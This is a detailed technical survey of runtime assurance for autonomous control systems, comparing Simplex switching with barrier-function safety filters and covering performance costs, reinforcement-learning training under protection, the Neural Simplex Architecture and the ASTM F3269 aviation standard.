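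General-purpose solvers stop when their estimates converge, so a failure can mean either that no solution exists or that the solver didn't find it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) separates the two cases for filters with a single barrier condition. The method adds up the most that each actuator can contribute to ḣ within its limits. If the total is too small to meet the condition, no safe command exists. Otherwise, the algorithm spreads the correction over the actuators, holds any that reach their limits there, and redistributes the rest, as in the example with two actuators. With n actuators, this takes at most n passes if the requested command respects the actuator limits.

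Rounding can still make an unsafe command look safe, so Autenrieb and colleagues check the result separately with interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error. The check confirms that the command satisfies the condition, confirms that no command does, or leaves the case unresolved. A confirmed command satisfies the condition only in the present state, and whether the next state will also have such a command depends on the choice of h. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

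### Why filters can chatter too

Hobbs and colleagues write that filters of this type eliminate chatter by varying the command smoothly. Jäger and colleagues, who argue for Simplex, list chatter among the main weaknesses of filters. The first claim is reasonable if the model is accurate and the correction is continuous, but real filters work in discrete steps with noisy measurements.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) traces one cause to states where L_g h is zero. There the command has no immediate effect on h, so the condition permits any command the actuators can deliver. The earlier cart on a track has such states. Its safe region is the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, where x₁ is position and x₂ is speed, and L_g h is −2x₂. When the cart is at rest at x₁ = 1, the filter lets it accelerate outward at its maximum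 of 1.41. One period of 0.1 s later, the cart is outside the region and the condition (with α = 1) requires at least 1.13 in the opposite direction, so the command reverses in a single step.

According to Brunke and colleagues, earlier work proved that such states are unavoidable when a single smooth function defines a bounded safe region. They therefore combine several barrier functions, so that another one still restricts the command where the first has no effect. They also derive an upper limit on the control period. In their tests on a real quadrotor drone, the filter with one function chattered and let the drone leave the safe region, while the filter with several functions kept it inside.

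*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) reports that a standard filter's output for a quadrotor chattered between −0.14 and 0.37 times the drone's weight. A remedy reduced the range to between −0.0016 and 0.02 but didn't remove the chatter completely.

Sensor noise also causes chatter, especially with higher-order barrier functions, because each differentiation amplifies the noise. In tests described in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), noise in position and velocity made the commanded jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) swing between its limits. Smoothing the measurements beforehand removed the chatter, but no run stayed safe, and the system overshot the boundary by 176 m on average. The proposed solution builds a memory of past measurements into the barrier function. This gave smooth commands,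 but a poorly chosen memory reacted too slowly and caused violations in 8% of runs.

A filter can also bring the plant to a halt. If a robot heads straight for a target behind a round pillar, the nearest safe command removes the forward motion and adds no sideways motion, so the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there. It is safe, but it needs a planner or a person to get it moving again. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites two papers on such undesired resting points, one of which also covers limit cycles, in which the plant repeats the same motion endlessly.

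### Filters that look ahead

An explicit barrier function requires a region computed in advance. If engineers can't compute one, the filter can simulate the backup's recovery from the present state, as the implicit check in Simplex does. At each point along the simulated path, the filter applies a barrier condition to the distance from the nearest constraint. A second condition keeps the end of the path inside the backup set. To determine how the present command would move these points, the filter also calculates a sensitivity matrix, which describes how a small change in the present state alters each future state.

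For the car, the critical point is where it comes to rest, d − v²/(2b) from the wall, which is the same h as before. More complicated plants need many conditions. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, which limits how fast a spacecraft may spin, the filter checks 61 points along a three-second recovery. The backup also has to be smooth so that the filter can calculate the sensitivities. A sudden cutoff at the actuator limit isn't smooth, so designers often use a curve that levels off near the limit.

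Predictive safety filters plan the recovery themselves. In each period, the filter solves a short-horizon optimal-control problem to find a sequence of commands that keeps the system within every constraint, brings it to a backup set, and starts as close as possible to the primary controller's request. The actuators carry out only the first command before the filter plans again. If the solver fails, the system follows the rest of the last valid plan, as in Black-Box Simplex.

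Such a filter changes each command very little, but the result may not be smooth. In the earlier example, the car was 35.2 m from the wall at 18.3 m/s when the network commanded an acceleration of 3 m/s², and Simplex braked fully. A predictive filter would brake at only 0.4 m/s² for that period, leaving just enough distance to stop. With no distance to spare in the next period, it would have to brake at 5 m/s². The filter with a small α is gentler because it intervenes earlier than necessary.

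### Blending two controllers

Another way to avoid a sudden switch is to mix the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ)u_P + σu_B.

The primary controller supplies the command u_P, and the backup supplies u_B. The weight σ on the backup's command rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches the edge of the safe region. In dynamic-weighted Simplex, the weight adapts during operation. A learned rule can set it, but that rule also needs verification unless a separate check limits what it can do.

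Blending is hard to prove safe because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller would pass a van on the left and the other on the right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle into the van. Jäger and colleagues note that opposing commands can cancel each other and that the mixture can create resting points that neither controller has alone. A proof therefore has to cover the combined motion for every state and blending weight.

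One way to get a proof for the car is to choose σ so that the blend meets the barrier condition whatever the network commands. At 40 m and 18 m/s with α = 1, the blend has to brake at 2.9 m/s² or more, even if the network commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². This requires a weight of 0.74. With that weight, if the network already commands braking at 3 m/s², which is enough, the blend brakes at 4.5 m/s². The filter would have left that command unchanged. Jäger and colleagues describe the same drawback in general terms, noting that for the proof to hold everywhere, the weight may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary.

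### Four designs on the same plant

Hobbs and colleagues compare Simplex and barrier filters on a double integrator, a system whose command directly sets its acceleration, as in the car example. They test an explicit version of each, which uses a precomputed region, and an implicit version, which simulates a recovery. The vehicle starts at rest 1.75 units from an obstacle. Its primary controller always commands the maximum acceleration of 1, and the backup controller brakes at 1. The controllers update ten times a second.

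The two Simplex versions behaved almost identically, switching from full acceleration to full braking. The two filters also behaved similarly, intervening more gradually and keeping slightly farther from the limit because of the α term. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the choice between Simplex and a filter mainly affects behavior, while the choice between explicit and implicit mainly affects what engineers must supply.

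The test is too simple to show every difference. The double integrator has an exact formula for its viability kernel, so the explicit versions started with a perfect region, which few plants allow. The comparison also used a single starting state and an exact model, so it shows little about the effects of noise or modeling errors, which cause much of the trouble on real machines.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) gives all four designs a common software interface. The table shows what each design needs.

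| Design | Engineers supply | Work in each period | Needs a backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | Recoverable region | Predict one step and check the region | Yes |
| Implicit Simplex | Backup set | Simulate the recovery | Yes |
| Explicit filter | Barrier function and α | Solve a quadratic program | No |
| Implicit filter | Backup set and α | Simulate the recovery with sensitivities, then solve a quadratic program | Yes, and it must be smooth |

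Filters also need derivatives of the constraints, and implicit filters need derivatives of the motion as well. Ravaioli and colleagues' software calculates these derivatives automatically, which removes a common source of human error. Simplex needs no derivatives, so it can use a detailed external simulator as its model.

### Choosing between them

Explicit Simplex has an advantage in computing time because it doesn't have to solve an optimization problem. Autenrieb and colleagues demonstrate that a filter with one barrier condition can also be fast and predictable, but they leave the worst-case time on a given processor to a separate analysis. According to Jäger and colleagues, a filter may have to solve a nonconvex problem when the command doesn't enter the equations linearly, which makes a guaranteed time limit hard to establish.

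Simplex is also easier to certify in most cases. Engineers can test a fixed maneuver on its own, and the switch has only two possible outputs. With a filter, they have to show that a solution exists everywhere in the region and that the solver finds it in time. The explicit filter's main advantage is that it needs no backup controller, but designers lose most of that advantage if they follow Hobbs and colleagues' advice and add one for failed optimizations.

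A filter that starts braking earlier than Simplex has more margin for modeling errors, but it uses up some of that margin by braking gently at first. For the same starting distance, a full-strength backup therefore copes better with weak actuators. Suppose the car's brakes have worn from 5 to 4 m/s², the software still assumes 5 m/s², and the network keeps commanding 18 m/s. Simplex takes over about 33 m from the wall, as in the first example, and the car hits the wall at 7.6 m/s. The filter with α = 1 starts braking at 50.4 m, and the car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. If Simplex had also started at 50.4 m, the car would have stopped almost 10 m short of the wall.

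No hardware experiment has yet settled the comparison. Jäger and colleagues' robot ran only Simplex, and Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor ran only filters. The applications listed by Hobbs and colleagues do follow a rough pattern. Simplex dominates in aircraft that avoid terrain or obstacles, where interventions are rare and a vigorous maneuver is acceptable. Filters are common in walking robots, exoskeletons and manipulator arms, which often operate close to their limits and need small corrections many times a second. Their list includes lane keeping under both approaches.

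For a plant of the second kind, the two designs work well together. The filter makes routine corrections, and an outer Simplex switch transfers control to a verified backup if the filter finds no solution, misses its deadline or lets the state drift too close to the edge of the safe set. The outer switch needs the same proof as any other Simplex design.

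## What runtime assurance costs in performance

Runtime assurance reduces performance when it keeps the primary controller from doing something safe and useful. This can happen even if the backup never takes over, because the primary controller may have to act more conservatively to avoid triggering it.

### Where the losses come from

Suppose the car's sensors detect obstacles up to 40 m ahead. A stationary obstacle could lie just beyond that range, so the car must always be able to stop within 40 m. With the backup that brakes at 5 m/s², it can drive at up to 20 m/s, ignoring the small margin for one control period. With the more comfortable backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the limit falls to 14.1 m/s. The brakes could still stop the car from 20 m/s, so the car loses 29% of its speed only because this backup's recoverable region is smaller than the viability kernel. Designers can reduce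 this loss with a stronger backup, several backups, as on Jäger and colleagues' robot, or a better calculation of the region, such as real-time reachability.

Safety margins lower the limit too. If the decision module allows for brakes that respond half a second late, the hard-braking car can drive at only 17.7 m/s, which is slower than necessary on every trip on which the brakes respond at once. Margins for sensor error have the same effect. Wan and colleagues cite work on filters that track uncertainty in the state estimate, which found that better estimates allow less conservative filtering.

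A crude backup controller reduces performance more each time it intervenes. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically performs simple halt procedures. Suppose a car brakes from 18 m/s for an obstacle that turns out to be a plastic bag. If the backup keeps control until the car has stopped, and the car then accelerates at 3 m/s², it loses 4.8 s compared with driving on. If the backup gives up control after one second of braking, the car loses only 0.37 s, so the late return of control accounts for more than 90% of the lost time.

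Finally, the checks take computing time. If the module and a neural network share a processor, a check that takes 25 ms of a 100 ms control period leaves 75 ms for the network. The designers may then need a smaller network or a second processor.

### Five measures and what they miss

| Measure | How engineers calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time under backup control | Control periods under the backup, divided by all periods | A primary controller that holds back to avoid interventions |
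| Number of interventions | Takeovers or corrected commands per run | How large they were and how long they lasted |
| Size of the change to the command | Sum of ‖u − u_des‖² over a run | Whether the changes affected the task |
| Volume of the permitted region | Size of the set of states in which the primary controller may act | Whether the task ever needs the excluded states |
| Task reward lost | Score without protection minus score with it | Whether the higher score came from breaking safety rules |

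A car that has learned to stay below 14.1 m/s never triggers its comfortable backup controller. It appears to lose no performance on the first three measures, but its trips take 42% longer than at 20 m/s.

None of the five shows directly whether an intervention was necessary. Engineers can estimate this by replaying the run in a simulator without the intervention. Fighter pilots make a similar judgment when they call an activation a nuisance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting false alarms, delays and margins alongside task and recovery success. It adds that a system that often stops unnecessarily hasn't resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness.

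A system with few false alarms may still fail to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that work on driving has focused on collisions, road boundaries and the feasibility of the next maneuver. A command can pass all these checks and still make it impossible to reach the remaining checkpoints within the vehicle's budget.

### The same task with and without protection

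Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The resulting rule for choosing commands is called a policy. The main task was a simulated docking in which a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. It must also obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

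The table covers the three-dimensional version of the task. Hamilton and colleagues trained these policies without protection but with a penalty for breaking the speed limits, then tested them with each design switched off and on.

| Design | Docked without protection | Docked with protection | Commands changed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0 |
| Implicit Simplex | 78.8% | 80.5% | 0 |
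| Explicit filter | 88.9% | 87.6% | 62 |
| Implicit filter | 79.6% | 3.4% | 724 |

The explicit filter intervened often but appears to have barely reduced success at the task. The contrast was larger in the two-dimensional version, where the explicit filter changed 135 commands per run and the Simplex switch changed only one, but the docking rates were 68% and 67%, respectively. A filter makes many small corrections well before the limit, and most of them didn't affect the outcome here.

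The implicit filter ruined the task by changing every command. Three other groups of policies, trained under this filter in different ways, all flew for an average of 727.078 steps and had the same average score to four decimal places, so the filter was apparently controlling the spacecraft alone, whatever the policy commanded. A fault in the filter or its settings is a more likely cause than the implicit approach itself, because that approach worked on the two-dimensional task.

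The zeros for Simplex also warrant some caution. The same policies broke a speed limit about once per run with the protection off, so one would expect the switch to have intervened occasionally.

### Small corrections that add up

A filter makes the smallest correction it can at each moment, which may lead to larger corrections later. For example, a drone that flies straight at a pillar needs no correction at first but must turn sharply when it gets close. A slight turn at the start would have required less correction overall.

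In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a simulated drone that had to pass two spherical obstacles. They trained a neural network to estimate the total correction the drone would still need from any state, and their filter uses this estimate to decide when an early correction is worthwhile. The barrier condition remains a strict requirement, so a bad estimate can waste effort but can't make the drone unsafe. They compared their filter with an ordinary barrier filter and with a predictive filter that optimizes 15 steps ahead, across 100 starting states.

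| Filter | Total squared correction | Average time per step | Longest time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.5 | 0.31 ms | 7.0 ms |
| Learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 ms | 37.7 ms |
| Predictive | 83.8 | 24.97 ms | 81.3 ms |

In one run, the ordinary filter passed the first command unchanged, while the new filter corrected it at once. Over the whole run, the ordinary filter's corrections totalled 218.0 and the new filter's 93.6. The drone kept 0.22 m from the obstacles with the new filter and 0.06 m with the ordinary one. The new filter needs more computing time, although even the slowest step fitted into the 150 ms control period. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the estimate works in new surroundings. Every drone reached its goal with every filter, despite the ordinary filter's larger corrections.

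### Training with the protection on or off

A policy trained without its safety filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) demonstrated this with a small Crazyflie drone following a path. Once the filter was active, a policy trained without it followed the path poorly, whereas one trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately.

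Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined three changes to the training. First, the filter corrects the policy's commands during practice, so the policy learns how the protected drone behaves. Second, each correction reduces the reward by α‖u_des − u‖², where α now sets the weight of the penalty, so larger corrections reduce it more. Third, each practice run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. Together, the first and third changes prevent violations during training, which makes it possible to train on a real machine. They report that the changes also shortened training and reduced chatter.

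However, the policy may come to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by switching the filter off after training. The table shows results for the two-dimensional docking task with implicit Simplex.

| Training | Docked with protection | Docked without protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| No protection, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% |
| Protection, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
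| Protection, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Protection, learning from the backup's commands | 2% | 0% |

The policies in the third row docked almost every time with protection, but only a third of the time without it. They had learned to rely on the backup to control their speed. The penalty for interventions reduced this dependence on this task and removed it on the three-dimensional task, where policies docked 89% of the time with protection and 92% without. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with protection always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random numbers used in training partly determine whether it develops.

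In the first row, runtime assurance nearly tripled the success rate of policies trained without it. Runtime assurance can improve performance when breaking a safety rule also makes the task fail, as a hard collision does in docking.

The last row shows the result of putting the backup's command in the training record instead of the policy's own. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the policy then explores too little near the limits. A more direct explanation is that PPO, the algorithm used here, learns from commands the policy itself chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that for such algorithms the record must contain the policy's original proposal. SAC, the second algorithm in the study, can learn from other controllers' commands, but policies trained with it rarely docked under any form of training. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards chosen for PPO.

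They rank training with penalties and no protection as best because they judge policies by how well they perform with the protection off. That is the wrong test for a system whose protection stays on permanently. With the explicit filter on, policies that had trained with it and been penalized for interventions docked in 93% of runs, compared with 68% for those trained with penalties alone. Dependence on the protection still matters in such a system, because a dependent policy triggers the backup far more often, which gives any fault in the backup more chances to cause harm.

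*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports a benefit from training with protection. Its policies choose both a command and how long to hold it, with the aim of sending fewer commands. Removing the protection and its penalty shortened the average interval between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 s for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s for a pole on a cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 s for a quadrotor. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped. In a variant with a fixed interval, the protection overrode the pendulum's policy in 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like the standard linear controller alone, so the learned policy contributed almost nothing.

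### The Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex designs, a primary controller that caused a takeover stayed disabled until an operator re-enabled it. That makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, but a neural network that makes one mistake in an unusual situation may still be the best controller for the rest of the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way for the network to learn from the mistake.

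Two conditions have been proposed for returning control to the network, which is called reverse switching. The module can simulate the network for several steps and return control if the network would not trigger another takeover, or it can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. A simulated rover uses the second condition. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over when an obstacle is about 0.41 m away, and the network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. A poor choice of return condition can cause frequent switching but can't make the rover unsafe, because the module still checks every command.

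While the backup is driving, the network runs in "shadow mode". In each step, it proposes a command that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator predicts the result, and the training program adds the proposal to its pool of examples. A command that would leave the recoverable region receives a reward of −20,000, and one that reaches the target receives 10,000. Every other command receives a small penalty that depends on the distance to the target. The network can learn from dangerous commands this way without the rover executing them.

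Phan and colleagues never use the backup's commands as examples, because the network might learn to imitate its cautious driving. They also tested the more common method, in which a safe command replaces the unsafe one in the training record. On a pendulum, policies trained this way proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Policies trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. This result agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' result for learning from the backup's commands. It held both for DDPG, an algorithm that can learn from other controllers' commands, and for one that can't.

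The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%. In those runs it drove for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 s, while an entire run with the network alone averaged 14 s. The backup stops, picks a safe direction at random and drives on until the rover is clear of obstacles, so it adds a lot of time whenever the module switches to it.

These interventions produced about 71,000 training updates. The table compares the network before and after those updates, running without the backup from 1,000 starting positions. It also shows the effect of simply continuing the original training.

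| Network | Would have triggered a takeover | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates in operation | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates in operation | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates in operation | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million further updates of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

The updates made during operation worked much better because they concentrated on situations that had caused trouble. Progress was uneven, and more runs timed out at first. Phan and colleagues offer no guarantee that retraining will improve a network. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout.

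In two other simulations, one of a pendulum on a cart and one of an artificial pancreas, retraining eliminated unrecoverable commands. Before retraining, the pendulum network had proposed such commands in 976 of 1,000 test runs, and the pancreas network in all 1,000. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained both networks, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### Does the trade-off disappear?

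*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) argues that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. It considers a perfect filter, which passes every command that keeps the plant in its viability kernel and replaces every other command with one that does. It proves that if a policy is optimal in training with this filter, and the filter stays on in operation, the system performs as well as the best safe policy.

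The proof uses two properties of the filter. The filter never changes the commands of a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy performs equally well with or without it. It also makes every policy's commands safe, so no filtered policy can outperform the best safe one. The best performance with the filter therefore equals the best safe performance without it. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues report no violations during training and final scores at least as good as those of unfiltered policies.

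The result holds only in comparison with other safe policies. A driver who accepts some risk of a crash can still arrive sooner. The result also covers only the end of training, not how long training takes.

Few real designs meet the definition of a perfect filter. A Simplex switch can meet it in principle, because the definition allows any safe command to replace an unsafe one. A latched switch doesn't, because it blocks safe commands until its release condition holds. A barrier filter with a small α doesn't either, because it starts braking the car while the car could still safely hold its speed.

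The hardest requirement to meet is the viability kernel, which engineers can rarely compute for plants with many state variables. If the filter protects a smaller region, training finds the best behavior within that region, and more training will not get the car with the comfortable backup from 14.1 to 20 m/s. The filter must also allow for every disturbance that could occur, so the possibility of a rare strong gust restricts a drone even on calm days.

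Runtime assurance reduces performance only slightly when the protected region is large and the task seldom takes the plant near its edge. Jäger and colleagues' robot comes close to this case, since it rarely needed its backups on the urban track. Performance suffers more when the plant has to work near the edge all the time. Musau and colleagues' model racing car had so little room on its narrow track that the backup did most of the driving.

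Performance also suffers when the backup's safe action conflicts with the system's purpose. The artificial pancreas should keep a patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Its backup can only switch off the insulin pump, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. The backup therefore guarantees only that glucose won't fall dangerously low. While the pump is off, glucose can rise above the upper limit, so an unnecessary intervention can harm the patient.

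## ASTM F3269: the aviation standard for runtime assurance

A manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its aircraft is safe, and ASTM F3269 describes one way to make that case. ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards, and its committee on unmanned aircraft, F38, issued the first edition in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

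### An alternative to design-time assurance

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance. Engineers assess how much harm each function's failure could cause, then develop the function with matching rigor, following documents such as DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must trace the software's behavior to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Developers can't trace a neural network's behavior this way because no line of its code implements a given requirement.

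Under F3269, the manufacturer can leave such a function unassured and apply design-time assurance to the components that supervise it. The standard calls the unassured part the complex function, but the term covers any hardware or software, complex or not, that has not gone through an accepted aviation process. For example, a car part with a long service record qualifies if its maker never produced the documents that aviation requires.

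In ASTM F3269, the "larger system" is the system being protected, which may be an aircraft, an engine or a smaller unit. To comply, a manufacturer turns the standard's rules into design requirements, writes them into the larger system's specification, and verifies that the finished product meets them.

### The components

F3269 divides the usual decision module in two and adds an input manager.

| Term in F3269 | Nearest term in work on Simplex |
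|---|---|
| Complex function | Primary controller |
| Input manager | None |
| Safety monitor and RTA switch | Decision module |
| Recovery function | Backup controller |
| Predefined bounds | Edge of the constraint set |
| Safety monitor trigger threshold | Switching condition |
| Recovery function coverage | Recoverable region |

The standard has 32 numbered requirements, and none of them covers the internals of the complex function. Designers "should" test that function and "should not" use runtime assurance to make up for poor design, but these are only recommendations, because F3269 uses "shall" for anything mandatory.

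The input manager turns raw data into data that the other components can trust. It must condition all unassured data, for example by rejecting values outside the possible range. It must also check all data for dynamic consistency by comparing independent measurements using a known model of how they behave. A compass reading of 90° passes a range check even if the aircraft is flying north, but comparing it with the direction of travel from satellite navigation would expose the error. The input manager must also report the accuracy, precision, update rate and delay of everything it passes on.

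The safety monitor can watch the complex function's output, the larger system's behavior, or both. If it watches only the behavior, it never checks the output itself. The paper *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021), written by people who worked on the revision, describes a debate about whether the output should also pass through the input manager. In the published edition of the standard, the monitor's copy of the output passes through the input manager, while the switch receives the output directly.

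If there are several monitors, an arbitrator has to resolve conflicts between them so that the switch always receives exactly one selection. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the function with the lowest-risk outcome. Only the monitor controls the switch, which must always pass on exactly one source.

A recovery function may use only assured data, must have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and must keep the system within its bounds. Another numbered requirement uses only the word "should" for notifying the monitor when the function cannot provide an output. A separate rule partly makes up for this by requiring designers to detect and handle failures of any runtime assurance component. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensors to the end of the recovery and prevent harmful jolts during switching, but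 the standard only recommends preventing chatter.

### Bounds, thresholds and coverage

Designers first set the predefined bounds, the limits within which the larger system is safe. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. Designers then set the trigger threshold far enough inside the bounds for a recovery to finish before the system reaches them. The complex function normally operates in the nominal region, inside the threshold. The recovery region lies between the threshold and the bounds, and there a recovery function controls the system. The system may return to the nominal region or stay safely in the recovery region under the recovery function.

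Coverage describes where this protection works. For each recovery function i, designers compute the set D_RFi of operating points at which they can assure, at design time, that it keeps the larger system safe or restores the lost function. For each monitor j, they compute the set D_Mj of points at which it reliably detects misbehavior. The coverage is then

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

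which contains every point that has at least one working recovery and at least one working monitor. The manufacturer may use the system only inside this set.

A drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an airplane might have one recovery function that lands it from any speed up to 15 m/s and another that makes it circle at 18 to 25 m/s. If the monitor works up to 28 m/s, the coverage runs from 0 to 15 m/s and from 18 to 25 m/s. The formula allows such gaps, but this drone would not be allowed to accelerate from hovering to cruising, because it would have to cross one. The designers would have to add a third recovery function for the transition or give up one of the two flight modes.

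The formula can also give false reassurance if designers apply it to all hazards at once. A monitor that checks only the edge of the permitted area would count as covering a point just above a hilltop, even though no monitor there warns of the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the monitor at each point must be able to trigger a suitable recovery. Calculating coverage separately for each hazard would meet this test.

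### Assurance levels

In the safety assessment, designers consider what would happen if the complex function failed, and this determines the development assurance level required of the components around it. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a function that would itself need level A, the strictest. The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery functions that bound it then all need level A too.

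This rule makes sense if the complex function gets no credit for reliability, because it might misbehave at any time and only the other components would prevent an accident. The rule also limits the savings, because the manufacturer has to bring four components to level A, which is expensive. The approach saves money only if those components are much simpler than the function they supervise. Nagarajan and colleagues cite work by Hook and colleagues on autopilots for small airplanes, which suggests that manufacturers could claim partial credit for any assurance the complex function already has.

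### An example: keeping a cargo drone inside its area

One of the standard's examples comes from ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo delivery. A small unmanned aircraft flies over unpopulated land, where a crash would put few people at risk. The main hazard is that it could leave this area and crash in a town. sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) reproduces the European rule for cases where the neighboring area carries a much higher risk. The applicant must show that the probability of leaving the permitted volume is acceptable given that risk.

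In ALAADy, the runtime assurance system enforces a geofence, a virtual boundary, and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses it. Nagarajan and colleagues give no distances, but some invented figures show how a designer could derive them. The aircraft flies at 40 m/s and 100 m above the ground, and its recovery function stops the engine and opens a parachute. The aircraft has to reach the ground inside the predefined bound, which is the edge of the unpopulated land.

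The 2017 edition defines the delays to add together. Suppose the sensors and input manager take 0.2 s, the monitor and switch 0.1 s, and the recovery function 0.7 s to start acting. The aircraft covers 40 m in that second and another 30 m while the parachute opens. It then sinks at 5 m/s for 20 s while an 8 m/s wind carries it 160 m. With 10 m added for navigation error, the monitor has to trigger at least 240 m from the edge.

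At a height of 200 m, the descent takes twice as long and the distance grows to 400 m. The designer can limit the height to 100 m or vary the threshold with height. The standard permits variable thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin. The calculation does not hold in winds above 8 m/s, so those conditions are outside the coverage and the operator must not fly in them.

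A false alarm here ends the flight and may damage the aircraft. A gentler recovery could avoid this by turning the aircraft around first. At 40 m/s and a 30° bank, the turn has a radius of 282 m, which is how much closer an aircraft heading straight for the edge gets before it flies parallel to the edge. The one-second delay adds 40 m, for a total of 322 m. The aircraft also has to stay clear of the parachute's threshold, or the monitor would end the flight in the middle of the turn. The turn therefore has to start about 560 m from the edge, even in still air, which leaves less of the permitted area for normal flight.

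The example also shows why designers have to tailor the standard. The standard requires the monitor to support a return from a recovery function to the complex function, which makes no sense after a parachute has opened. The recommendations acknowledge that a return may be impossible or undesirable.

### From the 2017 edition to the 2021 edition

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), had 9 pages and covered only the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft. The second edition has 21 pages and a broader title. It is still written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

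| Subject | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Software whose effects are hard to predict | Any hardware or software without accepted assurance |
| What the monitor watches | The aircraft's state | The larger system, the complex function's output, or both |
| Trusted components | "Pedigreed" | "Assured" |
| Delays | A separate definition for each | One general requirement and an appendix with an example |
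| Coverage | Not among the defined terms | A formula and two requirements |

The main text of the 2021 edition also omits two useful pieces of advice from the 2017 edition. The first was to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable. The second was to treat repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was faulty. The first omission matters more because simplicity is central to Sha's argument for Simplex.

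Another change in the 2021 edition is the aim of letting manufacturers improve the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. This is more cautious and realistic than claiming that a new primary controller needs no new verification, since an upgrade could change the timing or increase the number of recoveries.

The 2021 edition was still current in June 2026, according to GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The subcommittee responsible for F3269 has been revising a related standard on software dependability since March 2025, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025). There is no known public record of a similar revision or ballot for F3269.

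### How regulators have treated it

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions, shows that in 2017 the committee expected F3269 to become an acceptable means of compliance, a recognized way to demonstrate that a design meets a regulation. In the 2021 edition, the committee replaced this with the milder hope that the standard will "provide a means to accept" functions that are hard to certify.

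The FAA helped write the standard. Mike Vukas, one of Nagarajan's co-authors, worked there and contributed the appendix on a machine-learning autopilot. That doesn't mean the FAA has accepted the standard. When it accepts an ASTM standard for general use, it publishes a notice, as it did in 2022 for F3264-21, which covers normal category airplanes. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA later accepted F3264-25 for 65 sections of its rules for those airplanes. No such notice is known for F3269, but a manufacturer can still propose it to the FAA as a means of compliance for an individual aircraft.

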